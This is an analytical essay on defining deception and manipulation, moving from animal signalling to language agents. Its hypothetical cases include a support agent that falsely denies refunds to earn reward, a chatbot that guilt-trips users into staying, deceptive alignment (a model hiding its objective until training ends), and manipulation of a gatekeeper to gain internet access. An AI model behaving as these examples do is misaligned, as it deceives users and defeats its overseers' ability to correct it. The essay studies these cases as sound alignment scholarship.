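Artiga and Paternotte deliberately left open what it means to misinform. Birch shows that using Skyrms's definition causes a problem. Suppose animals have fewer signals than there are states, so the best they can do is use one signal for two states. The signal helps the receiver, but it always raises the probability of a state that does not obtain, so it misinforms by Skyrms's definition. If it evolved because of its effect on receivers, it would count as deceptive.

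Artiga and Paternotte replied in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that deception requires the receiver to end up representing the world falsely because the deceiver partly copied something else. The predatory firefly deceives in this sense if her flash makes the male represent a female of his own species. Merely hiding part of the truth does not count as deception. The revised definition gives the expected answer in both cases, but it depends on a theory of what a firefly's internal states represent, and Skyrms had wanted a definition that didn't need one. Under the revised definition, bacteria can deceive each other only if they have representations.

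### Whether the receiver must lose

Searcy and Nowicki's definition does not require harm to the receiver, but several others do. Skyrms included this requirement but doubted that it mattered much. Birch thinks biologists find it attractive because it lets them recognise deception without having to say what a signal means. Fallis and Lewis object that people often tell white lies for the listener's good. They add that a benefit to the signaller helps explain why a misleading signal persists, but harm to the receiver does not explain why anyone sends it.

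Artiga and Paternotte would drop both requirements, but in 2017 they had to invent their examples of animals that deceive for another's benefit. Birch found a possible real example in the pied babbler. Adults give a "purr" call when they feed their nestlings, which learn to associate the call with food by about two weeks old. Researchers found that hungry nestlings were more likely to beg when they heard it, and that playing recordings of the call at each feeding made them learn the association faster. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, even though they have no food. The fledglings approach them and so move away from the predator.

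Birch's own definition would count this as deception. A signal sent in situation *X* is deceptive if:

1. it makes the receiver do *B*;
2. the receiver does *B* because *B* benefits receivers in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because *B* benefits them in *X*;
3. the signaller sends it as part of a strategy; and
4. selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers doing *B* in *X*.

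The payoffs in the last condition may go to anyone. Male fireflies approach a flash because this leads to mating when the flash comes from their own species, so the predator's flash is deceptive. Males in the mating game go to the beach because they benefit whether the female is terrestrial or amphibious, so the half-truth is not deceptive.

Birch is more confident that the babblers' call is cooperative than that it is altruistic. In biology, an altruistic act must reduce the animal's own lifetime reproduction, and nobody has shown that purring near a predator does. Parents protecting their own young would not count anyway. He expects such deception to be rare, because the signaller must know better than the receiver how the receiver should respond, and must also benefit when the receiver does well. This is most likely when adults deal with inexperienced young.

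Even the babblers' call qualifies only if food fully explains why fledglings approach. Natural selection may also have favoured young birds that readily learn to follow the call because following it took them away from predators. The benefit in situation *X* would then partly explain their response, and the call would fail Birch's second condition. The feeding experiments show that the young associate the call with food but cannot rule this out.

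## The 2021 definition of deception, condition by condition

Kenton and colleagues did not try to settle these philosophical disputes. They took Searcy and Nowicki's definition of a deceptive animal signal, put an AI system in place of the signaller and a person in place of the receiver, and added one clause. On their definition, a language agent deceives a person if:

1. the person registers something, Y, from the agent, where Y may be the withholding of a signal;
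2. the person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

Kenton and colleagues added the clause about withholding. They also considered a simpler rule, that any unreliable signal is deceptive, but rejected it as too broad. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable only if receivers benefit from the information, so the rule would have counted a true remark that was no use to anyone as deception.

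### A support agent that closes tickets

Suppose a shop uses reinforcement learning to train a language agent that answers customers' messages. Each request opens a ticket, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the ticket closes within a week and 0 if it doesn't. A customer writes that her kettle stopped working three weeks after delivery and asks for a refund, which the shop's policy entitles her to. If the agent tells customers in her position the truth, 40% of their tickets close in time, because people send the wrong receipt or have further questions. If it tells them "no refund is possible", 70% close in time, because most of them give up.

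If the agent sends the false message and she gives up, she has registered the agent's message (Y). Giving up closes her ticket, which earns the agent its reward, and is sensible if the message means that the shop will not pay (X). But the shop would have paid, so X is false and the agent has deceived her. Anyone with access to the messages, the reward log and the refund policy could reach this conclusion.

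The 2021 definition doesn't depend on what the customer believes, just as the biological version doesn't depend on what a babbler believes. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that cites Kenton and colleagues for its functional definition, requires the signal to lead the receiver to form a false belief and then act in a way that benefits the system. If a customer suspects that the message is false but gives up because arguing seems too much trouble, the agent has deceived her under the 2021 definition but not under the survey's.

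Under the 2021 definition, the agent has not deceived the thirty customers in a hundred who do not give up. Ordinary usage is similar, since "deceive" is a success verb, as Mahon calls it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person who is not taken in has not been deceived, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The two senses differ when a customer believes the message but demands to speak to a manager. She has been deceived in the ordinary sense but not in the 2021 sense, because her ticket stays open.

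The condition about Y and X gives the signal its meaning. It should be easier to apply to a language agent than to an animal's call, because words already have conventional meanings, but its wording is loose. Taken literally, it requires only that the response would be appropriate *if* Y meant X, not that Y does mean X. Suppose the agent truthfully writes "We can refund you", and a hurried customer misreads "can" as "can't" and gives up. The ticket closes, which benefits the agent. The customer's response would be appropriate if the message meant that no refund was available, which is false. Every condition holds, yet few people would say that the agent deceived her. Excluding such cases requires adding that Y means X to receivers in general, as an alarm call means "predator" to babblers.

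### What counts as a benefit

A response benefits an AI system if it leads to higher reward or lower loss under the system's base objective, or if it serves a mesa-objective inferred from how the system behaves in situations unlike its training.

The benefit condition separates deception from error, which is an untrue signal that does not benefit the system. Kenton and colleagues thought the distinction useful because the two call for different remedies. Errors have many causes, including chance, and designers may never eliminate them all. Deception, as defined here, depends on what benefits the system, which designers can change.

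The shop could, for instance, check one reply in ten against its refund policy and subtract a penalty *P* from the agent's reward for each falsehood it finds. The average reward for the false message would then be

$$0.7 - 0.1P,$$

which is less than the 0.4 for a truthful answer if *P* is greater than 3.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a more ambitious remedy called *debate*, which Irving and others had proposed in 2018. Two agents argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, each agent should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. A second agent rewarded for exposing the first one's deception could tell the customer about the refund. But debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, who may find a simple lie more convincing than a complicated truth. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, but still think it is probably better to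 have agents that can debate than not.

Designers can also measure benefit more easily than biologists can. They choose the base objective and can record the reward for every ticket, while biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure.

Anyone applying the definition needs a baseline to compare the reward with, but Kenton and colleagues do not specify one. Of every hundred customers who receive the false message, 70 close their tickets. If the same hundred had been told the truth, 40 would have closed theirs. Between 10 and 40 of the 70 would therefore have closed their tickets anyway, so the falsehood made the difference for between 30 and 60 customers, and nobody can tell which ones. Comparing average rewards avoids this problem, because the averages are 0.7 per ticket for the false message and 0.4 for the truth, regardless of which customers the falsehood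 swayed.

Averages also help distinguish deception from honest mistakes. Suppose the agent checks the refund policy in an out-of-date database and tells the customer, as the database says, that no refund is possible. The customer gives up and the agent gets its reward. This single exchange meets every condition, as does the false alarm of a bird that mistakes a dove for a hawk and eats what its neighbours drop. Kenton and colleagues seem to have had patterns in mind rather than single exchanges. Their definition of manipulation includes a benefit condition for similar reasons, and they explain that it is meant to capture systematic behaviour that the objective encourages. The shop could look for such a pattern by correcting the database. If the agent then offers refunds, its earlier replies followed the recorded policy. If it keeps denying them, the reward is a more likely explanation.

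Whether a falsehood counts as deceptive can depend on whether it is judged by the agent's base objective or its mesa-objective. Suppose that in training, a ticket closed automatically once the customer stopped writing. A model that learned to make customers stop writing would have earned the same reward as one that learned to close tickets. The shop then changes its software so that only the customer can close a ticket, by clicking a button. The agent still falsely tells customers that no refund is possible, and they stop writing, but few click the button. Under the base objective, these falsehoods are errors because they gain the agent no reward. But the agent's behaviour suggests that its mesa-objective is to make customers stop writing, and the falsehoods still achieve that, so they are deceptive under the mesa-objective.

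However, using the mesa-objective gives up much of the designers' advantage. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, practitioners directly control the base objective but cannot directly specify a mesa-objective. An observer has to infer it, much as a biologist infers benefit. The base objective is also difficult to use, because often nobody computes a reward after training, so "benefit" has to mean the reward that the same exchange would have earned in training. It is even harder to apply to a model trained only to predict text, because the model's loss does not depend on how any reader responds.

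### Silence and misleading truths

Suppose the customer asks what she can do about her kettle, and the agent sends her a repair guide without mentioning refunds. She buys a new heating element and closes her ticket. Searcy and Nowicki excluded withholding information from their definition of deception, partly because rival animals have no reason to expect cooperation. Kenton and colleagues want AI systems and people to cooperate, so they count withholding as a possible form of deception by AI.

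The agent has therefore deceived her if its silence means that there is no refund. This depends on what customers are used to. She can reasonably take silence for a no if the agent normally mentions any refund that is due, but she can't infer anything from it if the agent mentions refunds only when asked. Mahon describes a 1987 Californian case, *People v. Meza*, in which a prospective juror said nothing and kept his hand down in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. Few silences have such a settled meaning, and every message leaves out countless things, so "Y means X" is least clear when Y is an omission.

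The argument from cooperation also leaves open whom the system should cooperate with. The support agent works for the shop and also helps its customers. If the agent were bargaining over a second-hand kettle, the shop would not want it to volunteer the lowest price it could accept, and most buyers would not expect it to.

An agent can also mislead someone with a true statement. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund on a faulty item, and it replies, "We refund unwanted items within fourteen days of delivery." The shop also refunds faulty items for two years, but she concludes that she is too late and gives up. If X is what the sentence literally states, X is true and the agent has not deceived her. But giving up is appropriate only if the message means that she is too late, which is false. Her response therefore suggests that X is the implied meaning, and on that reading the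 agent has deceived her.

Philosophers call such a statement a *palter*. In an example that Mahon quotes, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. John's question makes it fairly clear that her answer implies she hasn't seen him. The implication of a shop's message can be less clear. One customer may think that she is too late, and another that the shop will make difficulties. Both give up, but if the shop does make difficulties, only the first has responded to something false.

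Like the 2021 definition, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts falsehood, silence and implication as ways to deceive. The paper describes an experiment in which language models play the game *Among Us* against each other. It treats deception as an action that shifts the other players' beliefs and votes, and measures how deception affects the outcome.

### Harmless falsehoods, white lies and jokes

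Suppose the agent truthfully offers the refund but says the kettle's manufacturer was founded in 1921 instead of 1931. The mistake doesn't affect how many tickets close, so it is an error and not a deception. The distinction doesn't depend on harm. If the agent wrongly told her that the broken kettle was safe to take apart while plugged in, and this didn't affect her ticket either, that would be a far worse error, but still not a deception.

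A white lie can count as deception. Suppose the customer has two years to claim her refund but would put it off and forget. The agent tells her that she must claim it by midnight, so she claims at once, gets her money, and closes the ticket. Her response benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the deadline were real, but it isn't. This is deception even though she also benefits, because Kenton and colleagues, unlike Skyrms, do not require the receiver to lose. They would rather know whether an AI system's statements are true, even when a false one would help someone, and they expect that a system can usually help people without deceiving them.

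*Alignment of Language Agents* says that its definition counts white lies as deceptive, but this is true only of white lies that benefit the agent. If the agent tells a customer that his ugly kettle is a classic, and this cheers him up without affecting his ticket, the benefit condition isn't met. The untruth then counts as an error, even though the paper's reason for caring about white lies would apply equally to it.

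Whether a joke counts as deception depends on how the customer takes it. Suppose the agent writes, "Bad news: we can't refund the price of your kettle. We can only refund the price and the postage." She may briefly believe that she will get nothing, but if she closes her ticket because of the second sentence, which is true, the agent has not deceived her. If she stops reading after the first sentence and gives up, every condition holds. One could object that the whole message does not mean that there is no refund. The definition leaves open whether Y is the whole message or only the part that she read.

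For human speakers, intention settles such cases. A joke is not a lie if the speaker does not mean anyone to believe it. Mahon contrasts this with a con artist in a cheap bar who says, "Yeah, I am a billionaire. That's why I am in this dive", hoping his victim will take him for a billionaire in hiding.

### Reasons for leaving out intent

Kenton and colleagues give a practical reason for not requiring intent. If deception had to be intentional, identifying it would require ascribing an intention to the AI system, which is difficult now and may remain so for future systems. A functional definition avoids this step. The shop can find out that its agent denies refunds, and that the denials are profitable, without knowing whether the agent wants customers to believe anything.

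They also don't need intent in order to distinguish deception from a mistake, because the benefit condition already does that. The shop has the same reason to change the reward regardless of what happened inside the agent when it wrote the message.

### Lying, hallucination and truthfulness

On the traditional definition that Mahon sets out, a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false to someone else, intending the other person to believe it. A system without beliefs or intentions cannot lie in this sense. On a common account from Chisholm and Feehan, it cannot even make a statement, because that requires beliefs about what the words express and an intention in uttering them.

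A lie can also fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. By Mahon's traditional definition, the prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was. Likewise, under the 2021 definition, the support agent would not deceive anyone by saying "no refund is possible" if the shop had abolished refunds that morning.

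AI researchers usually call it *hallucination* when a language model fluently states something that has no basis in fact or in the material it was given. Deception in the 2021 sense depends on a statement's effects, so a hallucination can also be deception. Suppose the agent invents a rule that customers must return the original box. At first this may be a random error in a few replies. But if those replies close more tickets, training will make them more common, and the invented rule becomes a deception.

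Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021). They observe that GPT-3 makes several false statements in any long conversation, but that these usually do little harm, because people know not to trust it and few of its falsehoods are both believable and important. They worry more about falsehoods that a system selects for a purpose. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation for truth.

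In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues call Kenton and colleagues' account of deception "similar but slightly different" from their own account of lies. Neither requires intent. But a lie in *Truthful AI* has to be a false statement, which excludes silence and misleading true statements, and it is still a lie if the listener ignores it. It also has to result from selection, whereas the 2021 conditions require only that the listener's response benefit the system. Evans and colleagues suggest a more precise version that compares what the speaker would say in many slightly different situations. Its statements are lies if they would vary closely with its own benefit and hardly at all with the facts. Correcting the support agent's database is a small test of this kind.

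Evans and colleagues do not propose to police lies directly. They want AI systems to be *truthful*, which they distinguish from being *honest*:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)), \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)).$$

A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Honesty is hard to check, because someone has to determine what the system believes. Requiring honesty also leaves a loophole. If training rewards the support agent both for being honest and for saying "no refund is possible", the agent could earn both rewards by coming to believe that no refund is possible.

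No system can avoid every falsehood, so the standard that Evans and colleagues propose is to avoid *negligent* ones, which are unacceptably likely to be false and which an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard disregards why the system made the statement and how the listener reacted, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. The support agent's behaviour shows how far it differs from the 2021 definition:

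| What the agent does | Deceptive in the 2021 sense? | States a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "no refund is possible" | Yes, if the customer gives up | Yes |
| Leaves out the refund | Yes, if silence means there is none | No |
| Quotes the fourteen-day rule | Yes, on its implied meaning | No |
| Gets the founding date wrong | No | Yes |
| Invents a deadline that helps the customer | Yes | Yes |

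Evans and colleagues chose a narrow standard because outsiders have to be able to enforce it. A rule against harmful falsehoods would require someone to trace the effects of each statement, and would miss people who never learned they had been deceived. The 2021 definition has much the same difficulty, since it requires evidence of how the customer responded and what the agent gained. A regulator checking only whether the agent had stated a falsehood could read the message and look up the refund policy.

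The drawback is that a narrowly truthful agent may still mislead by omission or implication. Evans and colleagues hope that users can deal with this by asking further questions, which they call *truthfulness amplification*, but this protects only users who think to ask. The customer could ask, "Is that everything you know about whether I can get a refund?" A truthful agent would then have to admit that there was more or refuse to answer, and a refusal ought to make her suspicious.

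### Deceptive alignment

*Deceptive alignment* is a different idea from any of these, despite its name. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term for a hypothetical model whose mesa-objective differs from the base objective, but which acts as though it shared the base objective so that training will not change it. They give three conditions. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update. It must be able to work out that training is selecting it for a particular base objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

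Their illustration of deceptive alignment is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It gets five attempts, and training can modify it after each of the first two but not after the rest. If it goes to B on either of these two, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once in all. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three, so an agent that knew all this would choose this course. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, uses a slightly different definition of deceptive alignment.

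The support agent can deceive customers without being deceptively aligned. When it denies refunds, it may be pursuing the objective the shop gave it. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* makes the same point with an imaginary system that earns reward whenever its bank balance rises, and learns to trick strangers into sending it money. It could lie in its emails without knowing anything about its own training.

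A deceptively aligned support agent, on the other hand, might tell every customer the truth throughout training. Suppose its objective was to make customers stop writing, and the shop had added penalties for falsehood that would train this objective out of it. By telling the truth until training ended, the agent would deceive the designers instead. They would register its good record (Y) and release it unchanged, which would be appropriate if the record meant that the agent shared their objective (X), but X would be false. The release would earn the agent no further reward, because training would be over. It would benefit the agent only as measured by its mesa-objective, so the 2021 definition covers deceptive alignment only if benefit can be measured that way.

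## The 2021 definition of manipulation, condition by condition

A system can manipulate people without telling them anything false, so Kenton and colleagues define manipulation separately from deception. They begin with examples in which a person wants to do A and a language agent tries to get her to do B. The agent might charm her with compliments, make her feel guilty for preferring A, or belittle her and imply that choosing A would confirm the insult ("negging"). It might suggest that her friends would disapprove of A, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on its advice (gaslighting). It might threaten to stop talking to her, or exploit her fears about A.

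The 2021 paper adapts these examples from *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he last revised in March 2026. Noggle lists ten tactics that one person might use on another, including nagging and exaggeration, which the 2021 paper leaves out. Not everyone would call every tactic manipulative in every case. If something is dangerous, for instance, it may be fair to play on someone's fear of it.

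### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Because manipulation differs from rational persuasion, some philosophers have suggested that it works by bypassing the target's capacity to reason. Taken literally, this account covers very little and excludes all ten of Noggle's tactics. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as people imagine, but the target of a guilt trip can still think about whether to give in.

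On a looser reading, manipulation brings some non-rational influence into a person's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects this reading with Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This reading covers too much. J. S. Blumenthal-Barby's counterexample is a graphic portrayal of the dangers of smoking, which may put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new, though it isn't obvious that it manipulates them. Dressing up for a job interview is also a non-rational influence, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what the applicant is like day to day. Replying that some appeals to emotion are rational requires saying which ones, and that is close to the original question.

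A rival account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, a person believes what is true, attends to what is relevant, and most wants to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, which a manipulator can do by lying or by telling the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him.

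Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of this and supports it with two cases. In the first, Mike thinks his daughter Janice should save her money, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil, until she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike tells her that this was wrong until she feels guilty and returns it. Mike manipulates Janice only in the first case, because only the guilt about Brazil is excessive in his own view.

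Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest, because a person can make someone's motives worse without manipulating him. An adviser who tells a president that invading another country would help him win re-election gives him a bad reason to start a war, but doesn't manipulate him, because the adviser has only pointed out what is in his interest. Barnhill therefore requires that the target fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically not in her self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the circumstances. Manipulation can still benefit the target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine.

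The usual objection to the trickery account is that it doesn't cover charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. If a man threatens to sulk all weekend, his partner may correctly believe him and sensibly give in to avoid a miserable weekend. In 1996 Noggle thought that sulking did involve a faulty mental state. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should. In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle is less confident that such tactics depend on a fault in the target's mind.

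An account of manipulation as pressure fits these tactics better. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has neither convinced him nor forced him. In this account, a manipulator penalizes refusal, but not severely enough to amount to coercion. It covers nagging and emotional blackmail but not Iago, who manipulates Othello mainly by planting suspicions. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

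### Joining the accounts with "or"

Each account fails on cases that another can handle, so Kenton and colleagues combined them. On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. the person registers something from the agent; and
2. the person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) results from any of these causes:
   - something has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
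   - the person has adopted a faulty mental state; or
   - the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

Benefit means the same here as in the 2021 definition of deception. Definitions of human manipulation don't usually require a benefit, partly because it is often unclear what a human manipulator stands to gain.

The "or" lets the definition cover very different tactics. Charm may bypass deliberation, gaslighting leaves a person with a mistaken view of her own judgement, and a threat to stop talking to her imposes a cost. Peer pressure fits less well. If the agent truthfully says that her friends would disapprove, her belief is accurate and the cost would come from her friends, not the agent. The definition covers this only if the remark bypasses her deliberation.

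Kenton and colleagues cite Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 definition of manipulation also joined alternative conditions with "or". Rudinow began with three means of manipulation: deception, pressure, and playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it is directed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will leave the target unable to resist. The 2021 definition does not restrict pressure in this way.

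A definition of this kind doesn't explain why trickery and pressure are both manipulation. Noggle's more recent answer, from a 2025 book described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. This explanation is hard to apply to Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient, who may reasonably decide to take a pill to keep a good relationship with his doctor. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any set of conditions can define manipulation, and thinks that influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees.

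Designers don't need a unified theory of manipulation if they only want to detect it. Similarly, Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that.

### A lonely chatbot

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot with a reward for every minute a user keeps talking. A user says she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays for another half-hour, which earns it more reward. If she stays because she believes the chatbot, and it will not be lonely, she is acting on a false belief, and the chatbot has both deceived and manipulated her.

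A user who doesn't believe that a chatbot can be lonely may still feel guilty about leaving it, much as people cry over characters in films. Her guilt is the faulty mental state. It is less clear that the chatbot has put her under pressure, because it hasn't threatened to do anything. Telling her not to expect a friendly welcome tomorrow would have been a threat.

The company could not establish this from its reward log. Suppose that users who say goodnight stay for two more minutes on average after a plain goodbye, and twelve after either the message about loneliness or a reply that brings up a subject they love. Those last two replies earn the same reward, but only the message about loneliness works through misplaced guilt. The shop's records were enough to show that its support agent deceived customers, but manipulation depends on why the person responded. Applying the definition therefore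 requires evidence about the user's mind, though not about the system's.

Human raters could mark down manipulative replies, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this works only if the manipulation doesn't affect the raters too. They suggest that someone other than the user might do the rating. An outside rater would probably notice the appeal to loneliness, but would still have to guess whether it was why this user stayed.

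### Warnings, stories and frightening facts

Suppose a health service rewards an agent whenever a user reports a day without cigarettes. The agent vividly describes the last months of a man with lung cancer, and the user, who already knew the risks, throws her cigarettes away in disgust. Her disgust is not excessive, and the agent has not threatened her. But if the description worked by non-rational means, it bypassed her deliberation in the loose sense, and the agent has manipulated her.

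Noggle would disagree. In 1996 he gave the example of someone who vividly describes the plight of starving children so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He called this "non-rational counselling", because the speaker is trying to move the listener's emotions towards the ideal. The 2021 definition makes no exception for such counselling, but under its benefit condition, the agent's description would not be manipulative if the agent's reward did not depend on whether the user smoked.

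Stories can also meet the conditions. Suppose an agent earns reward from readers' ratings and writes a detective story in which all the evidence points to the gardener until the judge confesses. A reader who suspected the gardener enjoys the surprise and gives the story the highest rating. Her rating benefits the agent and results partly from her false belief about the gardener.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers plot twists, stories that play on emotions, and jokes that briefly mislead. They suggest that some of these might not count as manipulation if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They don't explain why this would help, and the reader would still be wrong about the gardener. Perhaps a false belief is not a fault in someone who chose to read a story expecting it to mislead her. People also disagree about which films are manipulative,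 and Barnhill thinks they are disagreeing about whether a sad film makes its viewers sadder than they ought to be.

Telling someone an accurate but frightening fact need not be manipulative. Suppose an agent earns reward when patients book check-ups, and it tells a man that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke. He is frightened, but he deliberates before he books. His fear fits the facts, and the stroke is not a cost the agent would impose. If he had panicked and booked without thinking, the same sentence might have bypassed his deliberation.

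The wording of a true statement can also make it manipulative. Suppose the agent tells a woman that her tablets double her risk of a blood clot. This is true if the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but the word "double" may frighten her more than one extra case in 10,000 warrants. Her excessive fear would be a faulty mental state, and if it made her book a check-up, the agent would have manipulated her.

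Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem for surgeons. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with an equivalent "10% fatality rate". Noggle rejects the argument that deliberately choosing between these wordings cannot be manipulative because the surgeon has to use one of them. He gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door. The passenger isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. An agent that has to choose some wording could likewise learn to choose the one that brings in the most bookings.

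### How broad the definition is

Kenton and colleagues call the breadth of their definition "a notable downside" but accept it for safety reasons. They would rather know about every behaviour of this kind, even when it benefits the person, and then decide whether to act. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

This defence is reasonable if designers use the definition to select conversations for review. It is weaker if they use it to set penalties in training, which would discourage gripping stories and effective health warnings as well as guilt trips. Even for review, a definition becomes less useful the more ordinary conversation it covers. Kenton and colleagues rejected a simpler definition of deception for this reason.

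The pressure clause may be the broadest part. Suppose the shop's support agent tells a customer that it can't send her refund until she gives her order number. She gives it, the ticket closes, and the agent gets its reward. Read literally, the clause applies, because the agent would have imposed a cost on her for not doing what it said. Rudinow's restriction would exclude this case, since asking for an order number does not play on anyone's weakness.

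The clause has no upper limit either, so it covers an agent that threatens to publish someone's private messages, which most philosophers would call coercion. Barnhill excludes simple intimidation from manipulation, arguing that a manipulator undermines a person's resistance instead of overpowering it. This overlap with coercion matters less to a safety team than the refund example, because the team would want to know about the threat whatever it is called.

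### Manipulation without intent

The opening examples describe what the agent "wants", but the definition does not mention intent. Kenton and colleagues support leaving it out by citing Marcia Baron, who argued in 2014 that human manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate. Baron says manipulation can involve "a combination of intent and recklessness", in which the manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. Such a person might flatter, sulk and exaggerate without thinking of himself as manipulative.

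Kate Manne makes a similar case with the story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but her behaviour still seems manipulative.

Baron thinks that a manipulator may be unaware of his aim but still has one, whereas Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition requires no aim at all. Applying Baron's view to a language agent would mean attributing an aim to it, which a functional definition is supposed to avoid.

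In 1996 Noggle took the opposite view, that manipulation requires intention. On his account, whether someone manipulates another person depends on what he himself thinks is true, relevant and appropriate for that person. A racist who sincerely tries to spread his fears is therefore not manipulating anyone, although Noggle thought the racist's behaviour might be worse than manipulation. One of Noggle's reasons was that people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. This reason has little force for a language agent if its designers, rather than the agent, apply the definition.

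Noggle also recognised that intention makes manipulation hard for outsiders to identify. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To tell whether Smith acted manipulatively, an outsider would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have.

Leaving out the manipulator's point of view also means that the definition needs some other standard for what counts as a faulty mental state. Noggle considered an objective standard but thought it unpromising, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. The definition could instead use the target's own standard. The user who stayed up with the chatbot might decide the next morning that her guilt was silly, or that she was right to stay. Kenton and colleagues do not choose between these standards, which makes their definition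 of manipulation harder to apply than their definition of deception. Anyone can check the statement "no refund is possible" against the shop's policy, but there is no similar way to check how guilty a person should feel about saying goodnight to a chatbot.

### Persuading a gatekeeper

Kenton and colleagues are particularly concerned about two forms of manipulation. One is feedback tampering, in which an agent manipulates people into giving it more positive feedback. The other is manipulation of a *gatekeeper*, the person who decides whether a text-only agent gets internet access or physical equipment. A manipulated gatekeeper could lift the text-only restriction, which would then no longer protect people.

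More freedom could benefit an agent whatever its objective. Let *A* be the set of actions now open to it and *B* a larger set that includes all of *A*. If *R(a)* is the reward for action *a*, and the larger set changes nothing else, then

$$\max_{a \in B} R(a) \ge \max_{a \in A} R(a),$$

because the agent can still do anything it could do before. The support agent, for example, could close more tickets if it could click the button itself. This doesn't show that training would teach an agent to seek more freedom. If no gatekeeper ever made such a decision during training, the agent would never have earned reward for influencing one. It would have to work out the advantage for itself, or carry over habits of persuasion that it had learned elsewhere.

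An agent could also persuade a gatekeeper without manipulating him. Suppose it truthfully says that internet access would let it check current drug warnings, and this is a good reason to grant access. The gatekeeper thinks carefully and agrees. He has not acted on a faulty mental state or given in to pressure, so the definition does not apply. But the agent has the same access it would have gained through flattery or threats, and can do the same damage with it.

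## How misspecified training data leads to false and manipulative text

A language model can learn to write false or manipulative text by imitating what people have written on the web, before anyone rewards it for a reader's response. Reward can lead to the same kind of text. A support agent rewarded for closing tickets may learn to deny refunds, and a chatbot rewarded for every minute of conversation may learn to make people feel guilty about leaving. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts imitation of human text among the ways AI systems can learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. *AI Deception* lists political propaganda, manipulative advertising and sycophancy among the bad habits in web text.

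### How prediction reproduces common mistakes

In next-word training, the model's loss for each word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Imagine that 60% of the texts that begin "If you smash a mirror, you will have" continue with "seven years of bad luck" and the other 40% with "glass all over the floor". If the model gives the superstition a probability $p$, and we treat each continuation as a single word, its average loss is

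$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.6$. The model does best by predicting the superstition exactly as often as people write it, and the formula takes no account of whether it is true. If the user's software always picks the most probable continuation, which is a common setting, the model will give the superstition every time.

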